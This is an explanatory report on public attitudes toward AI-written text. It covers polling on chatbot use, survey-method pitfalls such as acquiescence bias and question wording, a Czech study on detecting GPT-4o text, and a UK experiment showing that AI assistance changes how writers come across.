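# Public attitudes toward AI-written text: quality, creativity, trust and the fear of cognitive decline

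## What people are asked about AI-written text

AI-written text is text whose wording comes mainly from a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A text still counts as AI-written if a person asked for it, read it and approved it. Since ChatGPT's public release in 2022, pollsters and academic researchers have asked people whether such text is any good, whether they would use it for something important, whether they trust it, and whether relying on it makes people less capable. The answers are hard to combine because people use language models in very different ways when they write, and a reader can admire one quality of a text and dislike another.

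### How a language model writes

A language model writes one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. Given the text "I'm so sorry I missed your", it assigns a probability to every word or fragment that might come next. "Call" and "birthday" get high probabilities, while "gravel" gets almost none. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text until the reply is complete. Developers train the model first on a huge body of existing writing, then on examples and ratings that push it towards doing what users ask. Many products now let the model search the web or work through a problem before it answers, but it still writes the answer in the same way.

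Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, used this procedure with little added. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, the first 500 words of varied Czech texts and told it to continue in the same language, manner and style, though not necessarily with correct facts. They set the model's "temperature", which controls how often it departs from the most likely choice, to zero. In one continuation, a man called Patrik introduces himself as a mycologist and says he loves the smell and shape of mushrooms and the way they come up after rain. Patrik does not exist, and the model has never smelled a mushroom. Much of the unease about AI-written text starts from this lack of a real person or experience behind it, even when the sentences are good.

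### From spelling correction to the one-line request

Few people use a chatbot to continue 500 words of somebody else's prose. The lightest users write an email themselves and let the model correct the spelling. Heavier users have it reword a clumsy sentence, cut a report by half or turn notes into paragraphs, and the heaviest type a one-line request and send whatever comes back. "AI-assisted text" usually means text that a person and a model produce together, from light correction to heavy rewriting. There is no clear border between it and AI-written text. For example, a writer who accepts forty suggested rewordings in a one-page letter may have few sentences left that are wholly their own.

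People who write with AI use it more often for lighter tasks than to produce whole documents. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 US adult citizens, 45% of those who use AI to write had used it to reword particular sentences or phrases, and 32% to revise whole documents or messages. By comparison, 22% had it write entire documents that they then edited, and 14% had sent such documents without editing. About half had used AI for research or for ideas, which may leave no machine wording in the text. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of more than a million ChatGPT conversations in which about two-thirds of the writing requests were for changes to existing text.

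Pollsters rarely say which of these uses they have in mind. Elsewhere in the same poll, YouGov put drafting and proofreading into a single item. Ipsos (2026), in a March poll for the research organisation Epoch AI, asked about "writing or editing text", so people who had AI check their commas and people who had it write a eulogy would both answer "yes". The University of Iowa (2026), however, listed rewriting documents and drafting work materials as separate uses. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect (2023)*, an experiment with postcards, went further by asking participants two days later whether they had written a text themselves, edited one that the AI had generated, only chosen one, or left it to the AI altogether. Opinion polls would be easier to interpret if they made the same distinctions.

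### The five claims

Before their experiment, Milička and colleagues asked 254 Czech speakers to rate their agreement with nine statements about AI on a seven-point scale. Five of the statements are the most relevant to AI-written text.

The broadest statement is that automatically generated texts "can be as high-quality as texts written by humans". The word "can" makes this easy to accept, since someone who finds most AI text poor may still agree after seeing one good example.

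Another statement, that such texts "lack human creativity and personal style", combines two complaints. A respondent who finds a story original but blandly written, or strong in style but short on ideas, has no good answer to give. The word "human" is also a problem, because some people will feel that a machine lacks human creativity by definition.

The claim that AI produces grammatically correct text is much narrower. It covers things like word endings, agreement and punctuation. Grammatical correctness is easy to confuse with correct content, but an invitation in flawless Czech can still give the wrong date.

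The statement "I prefer to avoid using artificial intelligence when writing texts that matter to me" shifts the focus from the text to the respondent. Respondents decide for themselves which texts matter, whether a love letter or a tax appeal, and their reasons for avoiding AI may have nothing to do with quality. A man may think a chatbot writes better than he does and still want to write his daughter's wedding speech himself.

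The last claim is that AI makes people less capable or, in the Czech wording, that they are "becoming dumber". It does not mention writing, and it concerns people in general rather than the respondent. In their own survey, Lira and colleagues split the idea into separate statements that AI makes people less smart, reduces their ability to learn and makes them lazier. Separating these is useful because someone can put in less effort without losing the skill.

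Trust, which is not on this list, is relevant to all five claims. A reader may doubt the information in a text, the honesty of a sender who did not mention using a chatbot, or the sincerity of the feelings expressed. Survey questions are mostly about the information. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked US adults who do not use chatbots why they don't, and 45% gave distrust of the accuracy of the information as a major reason. This result is little evidence of whether they would object to a condolence letter written by a chatbot.

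### One apology, several verdicts

An invented case shows why the claims need separate answers. Daniel forgets his friend Anna's birthday dinner. The next morning he asks a chatbot, in one line, for an apology to a friend, and sends Anna the three-paragraph reply unedited.

Anna finds no mistakes in the email. It is better organised than anything Daniel has sent her in years, and in it he takes the blame and offers to make things up to her. But he could have sent all of it to any other friend. When she asks him about it, he admits that it came from an AI, and she decides that he has not really apologised.

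Anna can say without contradicting herself that the email is correct, well written, impersonal and insincere, and that Daniel should not have used a chatbot to write it. She has no reason to doubt the facts, since he did miss the dinner, but she doubts his regret. She cannot tell from one email whether chatbots are making him worse at apologising. If a pollster asked her only whether she had a good opinion of AI writing, her answer would depend on which of these things came to mind first.

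The wording does not make the message insincere, either. If Daniel had typed the same three paragraphs himself, Anna might have found them stiff, but they would have been his own words. She probably would not have minded if he had written four awkward lines and asked the chatbot to fix the spelling.

### Attitudes, beliefs, norms and behaviour

Anna's verdicts also include both attitudes and factual beliefs. Her judgment that the email is impersonal and worse for it is an attitude, because no test could settle whether she is right. She also believes that it contains no grammatical errors, which is a factual belief that a proofreader could show to be mistaken. People hold factual beliefs about themselves as well. For example, 25% of respondents told YouGov that they would always or usually be able to tell a person's text from an AI's, which researchers can check by asking them to identify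 some texts.

Her view that Daniel should not have used a chatbot expresses a social norm, a rule about what is acceptable for other people to do. When YouGov asked about such a norm for films, 50% of respondents said it was unacceptable for filmmakers to have AI write the script, and 33% said it was acceptable. Questions about behaviour are a separate type, and the answers show only what people report doing. In the same poll, 20% said they had used AI to write an email to someone, 23% had not but would consider it, and 52% would not consider it.

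Some survey statements mix these kinds. Someone who agrees that they are "concerned" about people becoming dumber reports both a belief and a worry, though a person can have one without the other. The preference for avoiding AI in important texts can be mistaken for a report of behaviour, but people with a deadline do things they would prefer to avoid.

Attitudes toward AI are a poor guide to behaviour, at least among young adults. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of US adults under 30 use chatbots, more than in any other age group. They were also the most pessimistic age group, with 48% expecting AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. A rise in use is therefore not evidence that people have come to approve of AI.

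### How many people use it

Chatbot use has certainly risen. In Pew's survey of February 2026, 49% of US adults said they use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, up from 33% in August 2024. Pew changed the question from "Have you ever used" to "Do you ever use", which probably makes the growth look smaller than it was, because someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could say yes to the old question but no to the new one.

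*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a higher figure from an Elon University poll of May 2026, in which 65% of US adults said they had used a language model in the past week. The two results seem inconsistent, because anyone who used a chatbot last week presumably "ever" uses one, so the weekly share should be smaller. Three months of growth would hardly explain the 16-point gap. The figures for individual products may explain more of it.

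| US adults, 2026 | Question about | Any product | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | ever using a chatbot | 49% | 44% | 24% |
| Ipsos, March | using an AI service in the past week | 50% | 31% | 21% |
| Rainie and Anderson, May | using a language model in the past week | 65% | 43% | 38% |

Pew's and Elon's figures are almost identical for ChatGPT but differ by 14 points for Gemini, the model behind the AI summaries above Google's search results. Among people who told Ipsos they had used Gemini in the past week, 47% had encountered it in those summaries. Someone who reads the summaries may well count as a language model user and still say they don't use chatbots. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read AI search summaries, so at least 11% of adults read them without reporting any chatbot use.

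The difference in questions is therefore the most likely reason for most of the gap, but not all of it, since Ipsos also asked about the past week and got 50%. *AI Usage in America* (2026), from the US polling firm SSRS, reports the same 65% as Elon for the same five days in May. The two figures may well come from the same interviews, in which case they don't independently confirm each other. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a monthly series that follows on from the Ipsos poll, now defines "AI service" for respondents at the start. Epoch AI warns that wording changes, including the switch from "past week" to "past 7 days", may affect the answers.

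Rainie and Anderson describe Elon's 65% as a rise from 52% in early 2025. But the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), the Elon centre that ran both polls, had asked in the earlier one whether people "ever use" language models. People who used them less often than several times a week made up 25 of the 52 points, so weekly use in early 2025 was probably well below 52%.

None of these totals measures how many people write with AI. Pew asked chatbot users about nine purposes, from medical advice to entertainment, but not about writing, although "tasks at work" must include a good deal of it. In an Ipsos survey, 59% of people who had used an AI service in the past week said they had at some time used one for writing or editing. That is about three in ten US adults, not counting anyone who hadn't used AI that week. YouGov asked more loosely how often people use AI tools to help them write,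 and 41% answered "rarely" or more often, including just 16% who did so at least weekly.

Young adults write with AI more than this. Lira and colleagues, working with the polling company Gallup in October 2025, found that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 28 had used AI for writing in the past month. Among adults of all ages, 54% told YouGov that they never use AI for writing. Pollsters also ask these non-users about AI-written text, and they have to answer based on what they have read that they know or suspect other people wrote with AI.

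## How attitudes to AI writing are measured

How critical people sound about AI-written text depends partly on the form of the question. Researchers mainly ask people to agree or disagree with a statement, offer them a choice of opposing answers, show them the same text under different author labels, or have them choose between texts. The first two methods record opinions, while the other two record reactions to actual writing.

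### Agreeing or disagreeing

The cheapest method is the agree-disagree statement, or Likert item. Respondents read a sentence such as "AI texts have no personal style" and mark a point on a scale, often of seven points, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Each answer shows both whether they agree and how strongly. But some people agree with almost any statement, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. According to Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions*, this bias is more common among less educated and less informed respondents, and stronger when an interviewer is present.

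In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023), Hill and Roberts measured how much people's tendency to agree with statements can distort survey results. They asked 53 questions across six surveys in the United States and China, giving each respondent at random either a statement or its negation. For example, some respondents judged whether Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, and others judged whether he did not. If people responded only to the content, the same share would believe the rumour in both versions. On most questions the shares differed, and the original wording sometimes overstated belief by 40 or 50 percentage points.

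Those extremes come from questions about rumours and statistics that many respondents knew little about. Hill and Roberts suggest that people may default to agreeing when they don't know what to answer. That is a particular worry for polls on AI writing, because many respondents have little experience of it.

Surveys can correct for people's tendency to agree with statements by giving each half of the sample an opposite wording and averaging the results. Suppose 64% of one half agree that AI is making people less capable, and 44% of the other half disagree that people are as capable as ever. If the tendency to agree is equally strong in both halves, it has raised the first figure by ten points and lowered the second by ten, so the true share is 54%.

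### Offering both sides

Pew Research Center advises letting respondents choose between opposing answers. In June 2025 it asked 5,023 US adults whether AI would make people better or worse at thinking creatively, and also offered "neither" and "not sure". Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that 53% chose worse, 16% better and 16% neither, and nearly all the rest were not sure. If the only options had been to agree or disagree that AI harms creative thinking, the people in the middle would have had to pick a side. The share agreeing could then have been anywhere from 53% to 84%, even with the same underlying opinions.

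Two balanced questions on the same topic can give very different results. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), which covers a survey from the following February, only 22% of chatbot users said that chatbots hurt "how creative you are". This isn't evidence that Americans had become less worried about creativity in eight months, because Pew had first asked everyone about people in general and later asked chatbot users about themselves. The later question also had no "not sure" option, so some of the 35% who chose "neither" may not have known.

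Pew reverses the order of the answers for some respondents because people filling in a form tend to choose from the top of the list. The order of the questions also affects the results. In a December 2008 poll, 88% of respondents said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country when they were asked straight after a question about President Bush, compared with 78% when they were not. Asking about students cheating with chatbots would probably make answers to a later question about the quality of AI text more negative in the same way.

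### Changing the label

People answering opinion questions about AI writing have to imagine the text. In a label experiment, they read an actual text, and the researcher varies only what they are told about its author. If readers rate the same paragraph lower when told that AI wrote it, the difference cannot come from the writing and is called a label effect.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) varied the actual author of pieces of advice separately from the authorship label. Participants rated AI-written advice better overall than advice written by people, but they gave lower marks for overall quality and emotional empathy when they believed an AI was the author. A survey question about whether AI gives good advice would not separate these two reactions.

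Participants with more positive attitudes to AI also rated the advice higher. This may be because people who like AI like what it writes, but some people give high marks to everything, both on attitude scales and to texts, which would produce the same correlation.

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) used a before-and-after version of the method, with texts from 18 writing scenarios. Readers rated the fictitious author of a text, learned what percentage of it AI had generated or edited, and then rated the author again. This design needs fewer people because each reader's first rating serves as the comparison for the second. But readers who rate an author again right after the disclosure can guess what the researchers are looking for, and may change their ratings to match. Showing each label to a different group avoids this problem.

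### Choosing between texts

The last method is to show people two texts and make them pick the better one, the clearer one, or the one that a human wrote. Acquiescence bias can't affect the result because people aren't asked to agree with anything, and guessing gives a known baseline of 50%. When people judge texts one at a time, a general leaning towards one answer affects the results. For example, in *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues had 214 participants label 500 texts in ten genres. Participants were right about 59% of the time, with a slight tendency to answer "human".

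Choices show how people react to particular texts, but not what they think of AI writing in general. To find out whether choices and general opinions are connected, researchers have to collect both from the same people.

### The Czech study

In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (2025), the published version of their work with GPT-4o's Czech continuations, Milička, Marklová and colleagues had 254 participants rate the nine statements about AI before judging any texts. Most came from a university laboratory's pool of volunteers and of students earning course credit. The participants' average age was 24, 180 were women, and 248 reported having a bachelor's degree or higher. That last number is surprisingly high for a pool with so many students, and some may have named the degree they were studying for. The researchers had already dropped 33 people who failed the attention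 checks. One check asked whether a pair of texts about the Gobi Desert had been about education, Czech history, deserts or libraries.

Each participant saw 17 pairs of passages about 100 words long. In each pair, one passage was the real continuation of a text and the other was a continuation by GPT-4o. Participants decided which was easier to read and which a human had written, then rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A randomly chosen group learned after every pair whether they were right. The passages covered many kinds of writing, whereas most detection studies use only one. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025), for example, used Czech poetry.

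Participants identified the human text 55.4% of the time without feedback (95% confidence interval 52.0% to 58.7%) and 65.1% of the time with it (62.4% to 67.8%). Out of 17 pairs, that is about 9.4 and 11.1 correct, compared with 8.5 from guessing. The feedback group's odds of a correct answer rose by about 70% over ten trials, while the group without feedback did not improve. Participants without feedback were also less accurate the more confident they were, and they were right less than half the time when they gave the maximum confidence rating.

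Participants in both groups made errors partly because they tended to assume that the text that was easier to read was the human one, while they found the AI text easier in about 70% of pairs. In the group without feedback, the odds of a right answer were 7.9 times as high when the human text seemed easier. Given the group's overall accuracy, this implies that they got roughly 85% of those pairs right and 43% of the others. The same calculation for the feedback group gives about 82% and 58%. Feedback therefore seems to have helped almost only with the pairs in which the AI text seemed easier. These accuracy estimates are rough because the odds come from a model that also adjusts for other factors.

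Participants without feedback also expected AI to write formal, tightly connected prose full of nouns, like an administrative document. They did better when the AI passage fitted this stereotype.

### Nine statements and eighteen tests

The researchers expected people with more positive attitudes to AI to be better at spotting AI-written texts. To test this, they fitted a statistical model for each group that included all nine attitude statements, age, education, frequency of AI use and other variables. The table shows how the odds of a right answer change with each extra point of agreement. An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and the p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the statement had no connection with accuracy.

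| Statement, paraphrased | Odds ratio with feedback (p) | Odds ratio without feedback (p) |
|---|---|---|
| AI can make daily life better | 1.095 (0.210) | 1.086 (0.263) |
| AI is a danger to people's safety | 1.011 (0.861) | 0.975 (0.661) |
| AI texts can be as good as human ones | 1.103 (0.146) | 0.989 (0.864) |
| AI texts are short on human creativity and individual style | 1.044 (0.501) | 0.990 (0.874) |
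| AI cannot really understand as people do | 1.063 (0.282) | 1.073 (0.263) |
| AI's texts are grammatically correct | 0.984 (0.793) | 1.260 (<0.001) |
| I would rather not use AI for texts that matter to me | 1.130 (0.022) | 0.925 (0.181) |
| I worry that AI use is making people dumber | 1.011 (0.838) | 1.054 (0.313) |
| What AI can do in writing fascinates me | 1.015 (0.845) | 0.987 (0.871) |

Only two of the 18 results reach the usual 5% threshold, and neither appears in both groups. People who used AI more frequently also did no better.

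The stronger result is for grammar, in the group without feedback. Each extra point of agreement multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.26 (e^0.231, where 0.231 is the model's coefficient). An increase of four points, such as from 3 to 7, multiplies the odds by about 2.5. In a group that averages 55.4%, this is roughly the difference between getting 44% and 66% of pairs right. The confidence interval for the four-point increase is wide, with factors from 1.5 to 4.2.

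With 18 tests at the 5% level, chance alone should produce about one significant result (18 × 0.05 = 0.9). The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 18, or about 0.0028. The grammar result remains significant, since its test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.0003, but the avoidance result, at 0.022, is not. The avoidance result was also reversed in the other group, where people who preferred to avoid AI did slightly worse.

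The grammar result also makes sense, because someone who expects AI to make grammatical mistakes may take a clumsy human sentence for machine output, although GPT-4o's Czech was largely correct. Feedback would soon correct this expectation, which would explain why the effect is missing from the feedback group. But participants filled in the questionnaire first, so the statement about grammar may have prompted some of them to look for mistakes.

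The article does not report how many participants agreed with each statement. Its data are public, so others can count the answers, but the totals would describe 254 mostly young and educated volunteers rather than Czechs in general.

### One statement per claim

The wording of two statements would be a problem even with a better sample. One combines creativity with personal style, which makes it what Pew calls a double-barrelled question. The other, about avoiding AI, referred to texts "that matter to me" when participants read it, but the results section changes the meaning by calling them "important texts". An insurance claim is important, but few people care how it sounds as long as the insurer pays. A post about a favourite band may matter a great deal to its writer but to nobody else.

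Loaded words such as "dumber" can change survey results. In a 2005 Pew poll, 51% of respondents favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but 44% favoured letting doctors assist them in "committing suicide".

Acquiescence bias is harder to spot. Four of the nine statements favour AI and five are critical of it, so a person who agreed with everything would look fairly neutral overall while still raising the level of agreement with each statement. None of the statements is the reverse of another, so researchers can't measure this bias or subtract it. It was probably small among people this educated, but it would be larger in a poll of the general public with the same statements.

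### Longer scales

Psychologists usually ask several questions about the same attitude and combine the answers, so that one badly worded question affects the result less. The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) scores positive and negative attitudes separately, while ATTARI-12 combines favourable and unfavourable statements in a single score. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) used a shorter, five-item scale. Its reliability was 0.85 for the positive items and 0.77 for the negative ones. Reliability measures how consistently people answer the items in each set, with 1 being perfect consistency, but doesn't show whether the items measure the right thing.

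These scales measure attitudes to AI in general, which is a problem for studying attitudes to AI writing. When Pew asked Americans in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots and science fiction, and just 1% writing and editing. Someone may score high on a general scale because they like AI's uses in medicine, yet still dislike AI-written emails.

Most of the scales that concern writing measure something other than the quality of the text. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) developed a scale of how students rely on AI and tested it with a main sample of 382. Its additional questions on grammar, originality and overall quality all begin "I use generative AI tools to", so a student who thinks AI's grammar is excellent may still disagree because they don't need the help.

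Other researchers have borrowed questions or written their own. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of people writing messages of gratitude, took its questions on ownership and control from an earlier experiment with postcards, changing "postcard" to "text". Participants also moved a slider between "Me" and "AI" to show who the finished text should belong to. Four questions about the text itself, such as whether participants liked its flow and would send it to friends or family, come closest to measuring quality, but they are meant for the person who wrote with the AI, not for a reader. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) looked for a validated scale of how well AI output matches a writer's own ideas, found very little, and created a simple one. There seems to be no validated scale of what readers think of AI-written text.

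### What people say they would do

Answers to questions about hypothetical behaviour are hard to check. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 20% of people who did not use chatbots thought they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year. Pew could find out how many were right because it surveys the same panel members repeatedly, but most pollsters can't do this. Answers to a question such as "Would you use AI to write a wedding speech?" mainly reflect how people like to see themselves.

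*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* found a gap between opinion and behaviour in two small studies (30 and 96 participants) of postcards written with GPT-3, a model from 2020. Participants generally did not see themselves as authors of the AI's text, but when they had to say who wrote it, they often left the AI out. A survey of their opinions alone would have suggested that they would credit the AI.

### Who answers

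Pollsters learn little from even a good question if the people who answer it don't represent the public. They recruit a probability panel by inviting people chosen at random, whereas people sign themselves up for an opt-in panel, usually for small rewards.

Pew's American Trends Panel is a probability panel. Pew draws addresses at random from a US Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, then invites the adult with the next birthday in each household. Members answer most surveys online and get $5 to $15 for each. For the February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues invited 5,854 members, of whom 5,119 took part, a response rate of 87%. The rate falls to 3% when it also counts people who ignored the original invitation or had since left the panel.

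Pew tries to correct for this by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age and education. It can't do this for characteristics on which it has no population figures. If people who distrust technology are less likely to join a mostly online panel, Pew will underestimate hostility to AI. The published margin of error, 1.6 percentage points, does not include this error. The margin is wider than the 1.4 points for a simple random sample of the same size because weighting makes the estimates less precise. Pew asked only half the sample some questions, including the one about Gemini, which widens the margin for those questions to about 2.3 points.

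Gallup and SSRS, which did the interviews for Pew, recruit their panels at random, whereas YouGov relies on volunteers. The pollsters also ask about AI use over different periods, from the past week to "ever", so their figures cannot be combined into a single trend. Changes in wording can make even one pollster's trend doubtful. Until 2026, Pew explained what AI was before asking how much people had heard about it. When it dropped the explanation, the share who had heard "a lot" went from 47% to 48%, but the new wording could have hidden a larger rise or a fall.

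Courtney Kennedy, head of methods at Pew Research Center, says in a *Q&A* on threats to polling that opt-in polls can give similar results to probability polls for the views of all adults, but they do worse on young adults and rare behaviour. People who rush through surveys for the reward tend to answer "yes", and a few of them can seriously distort a small figure. If 2% of people have sent a condolence letter written by AI, and 4% of the sample says yes to everything, the poll will show about 6%. The same respondents would raise the result for an opinion held by half the population only from 50% to 52%.

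### Polls by AI companies

Companies that sell AI also run polls about it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), whose authors are all from Google or the Ad Council's research institute, reports a survey of 1,503 Americans in May 2025. A market research agency provided a sample that matched the census on age, gender, race, region and income, and paid people in credit for gift cards. The authors call the sample representative, but matching on five characteristics doesn't make a sample random. Automated checks turned away 338 people before they started, and the authors later removed 57 more who showed signs of carelessness, such as answering too fast or contradicting themselves.

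The results are unflattering to Google's products. Seventy percent of respondents thought that generative AI at least sometimes makes mistakes, and a majority thought that it at least sometimes makes typos and grammatical errors. A sponsor has more influence over the questions than over the answers. Part of this survey tested statements about AI mistakes that a company might show to users, and it included no question about whether people wanted AI-written text.

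### Respondents who use AI

People who take surveys online can now have AI answer for them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answered surveys coherently and passed the checks for bots. The study proved that this was possible, but not that it was common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that completing one survey from a link is much easier than maintaining a fake identity on a managed panel, which Westwood had not tested. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits online participants for researchers, and another used to advise it.

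Prolific also funded a 2026 study of how often AI-written text appears in online survey responses. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that was probably not human. The figure was about 16% for Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Westwood pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has refused to let outsiders examine its detection tool.

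In October, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published stronger evidence in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tested their checks on 211 people in person and kept five that humans rarely failed but AI agents often did. Only 2.4% of these people failed at least one of the five. Online, the failure rate varied widely by platform, from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk.

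Zhang and colleagues also asked whether it was ethical to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among the people they tested in person. When they removed the suspected AI responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. AI responses can therefore make the public look more relaxed about AI than it is. But some of the removed responses may have come from real people who let AI answer for them and saw nothing wrong with it, so the correction may also have removed genuine opinions.

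Random panels are much less exposed to this. People can't sign up for Pew's panel, and its members take fewer than two surveys a month at an average of $11 each, which leaves little opportunity for large-scale fraud. A member could still ask a chatbot for help with a single answer, and on opt-in platforms this may be common. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some of them may not have been using a chatbot, but when researchers ask people to describe AI writing in their own words, AI may write some of the answers.

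## Stated opinions and blind judgements of quality

People who disagree about the quality of AI-written text may be judging different things. One person may be thinking of AI text in general, as they imagine it, while another has in mind a particular text that they read without knowing who wrote it. Labelling a text as AI-written can also lower people's opinion of it, and suspecting that AI wrote it may have a similar effect. Someone can say that AI writes badly, prefer an AI paragraph in a blind test and then rate it lower after seeing the label, and be sincere each time.

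### Opinions of AI text in general

Americans rate AI more highly when they compare it with themselves than when they compare it with professionals. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, a US poll, 46% of respondents thought AI was worse than professionals at writing news articles, 21% thought it was about as good and 17% thought it was better. TheWrap's *Most US Adults Think AI Does Better Work Than They Do* describes an older poll of more than 2,000 US adults, most of whom thought AI did better than they did at tasks such as drafting emails. Essay writing was the only task on which fewer than half (45%) thought so. The two polls don't conflict, since few people write as well as a professional journalist.

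Many polls ask about preferences instead of quality. In February 2026, YouGov found that 72% of 2,014 British adults would be less likely to read an article if AI had written part of it, while 3% would be more likely. In Ipsos' *People still largely prefer humans to create content, not AI*, roughly three-quarters of US respondents wanted their news to come from humans. McCormick (2025), in *Human Triumph*, reports that this preference grew slightly for online news, from 69% in February 2023 to 74% in July 2025. Language models improved greatly between those dates, which suggests that the preference has little to do with how well they write. The preference also doesn't stop people from writing with AI themselves. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports that the share of Americans who never do so fell from 60% in August 2025 to 51% a year later.

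Pew came closer to separating quality from authorship. In June 2025 it asked US adults to imagine finding a news article informative and then learning that AI had been used to write it. In Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, 56% said they would like the article less, 36% said their view would not change and 7% said they would like it more. Because the question assumes that the article was good, the 56% were predicting how they would react to learning that AI was used, not judging how well AI writes.

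### A blind test with 10,000 readers

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues tested what readers think when nobody mentions AI. In June and July 2025 they recruited 1,501 UK adults through Prolific as writers, matching the sample to the census on age, gender and race. For each of three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination, each writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words giving their opinion.

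One of three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT) then wrote its own paragraph for the same person. Sometimes the model was given only the 0–100 rating, sometimes the list of reasons and sometimes the person's finished paragraph. Writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, then chose which of the two paragraphs they would use to explain their view to someone.

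They edited the AI's paragraph in only 23% of cases, and usually changed very little. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, preferred their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. Laziness can't explain this, because they had already written their own. In just over half of the cases where they chose the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

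Another 10,017 UK adults then rated ten paragraphs each, without knowing that AI had written any of them. The questions covered 29 dimensions of the text, the writer's opinions and emotions, and what sort of person the writer seemed to be. On 100-point scales, readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer, 8.7 points more relevant and 23.4 points more informative than paragraphs the same writers had written alone. With AI assistance, the writers seemed 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their views. They also seemed more optimistic, less angry, better educated and richer.

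The main comparison left out cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, because they presumably would not have sent the AI's version to anyone. Including these cases made no real difference to the results. The average change across the 20 numerical scales was also similar for all three models, at 8.8 points for Claude, 8.7 for DeepSeek and 8.6 for ChatGPT.

How much the writer gave the model mattered more. The average change was 10.5 points when the model had only a rating and 10.2 when it had a list of reasons. It fell to 6.0 points when the model had to "improve" a finished paragraph and 4.8 when it had to "rewrite" one. So even people who write a full draft before asking for help come across differently than they would have on their own.

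These ratings measure how informative a paragraph seemed, not whether it was true. A model given only a writer's agreement score, such as 80 out of 100, has to supply every reason itself, and readers will credit the writer with knowing those reasons. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with the writers' answers about themselves and found that AI assistance had made the impressions less accurate.

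The comparison is also with ordinary people writing about a randomly chosen topic for a survey, not with journalists. AI helped the weakest writers most. Those whose own paragraphs had seemed unconfident (at the 10th percentile) gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, while those at the 90th percentile gained 2.6. This fits the polls, in which people think AI writes better than they do but worse than professionals. These uneven gains also made the writers seem more alike with AI than without it on 22 of the 29 dimensions.

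### Which changes writers accept

The writers liked some of these effects and disliked others. Röttger and colleagues asked them how much they agreed that they were "okay with" AI changing their writing in each way, with 50 meaning ambivalent. The average was 80.8 for making it clearer, 72.5 for making it more informative and 71.7 for making it more relevant, but 35.0 for making their political views seem more extreme. Writers also generally disliked the idea of AI changing the emotions they seemed to express or their apparent social background, even though they had just approved paragraphs that made all of these changes.

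To find out whether the original writers had simply not noticed, the researchers repeated the experiment in late 2025 with 669 new writers. Most of them saw a pop-up warning before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose between the versions. Some warnings said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme and writers seem less open to changing their minds. Others mentioned only the welcome effects, or both kinds. None of the warnings significantly changed how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. Without a warning, they edited it 23.1% of the time and preferred it 57.8% of the time.

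Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation, which leaves the possibility that writers accept the unwelcome changes to get the welcome ones. But the warnings described what AI tends to do, and a writer could believe them and still see nothing extreme in the paragraph in front of them. It is hard to judge how extreme you will seem to a stranger when you already agree with the text. Each group also had only 150 to 190 writers, so the study could have missed a change of a few percentage points.

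A further experiment gives better evidence of a trade-off. Instructing the models to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the extra extremity (6.2 points, versus 7.4 without the instruction). The researchers then had the models write ten versions of each paragraph, and used two other models, trained on the earlier readers' ratings, to pick the version predicted to seem about as extreme as the writer's own text. This cut the extra extremity to 3.4 points, but also removed about 27% of the gain in clarity and a similar share of the gain in confidence. Writers preferred the AI's version 48.8% of the time, down from 58.9%.

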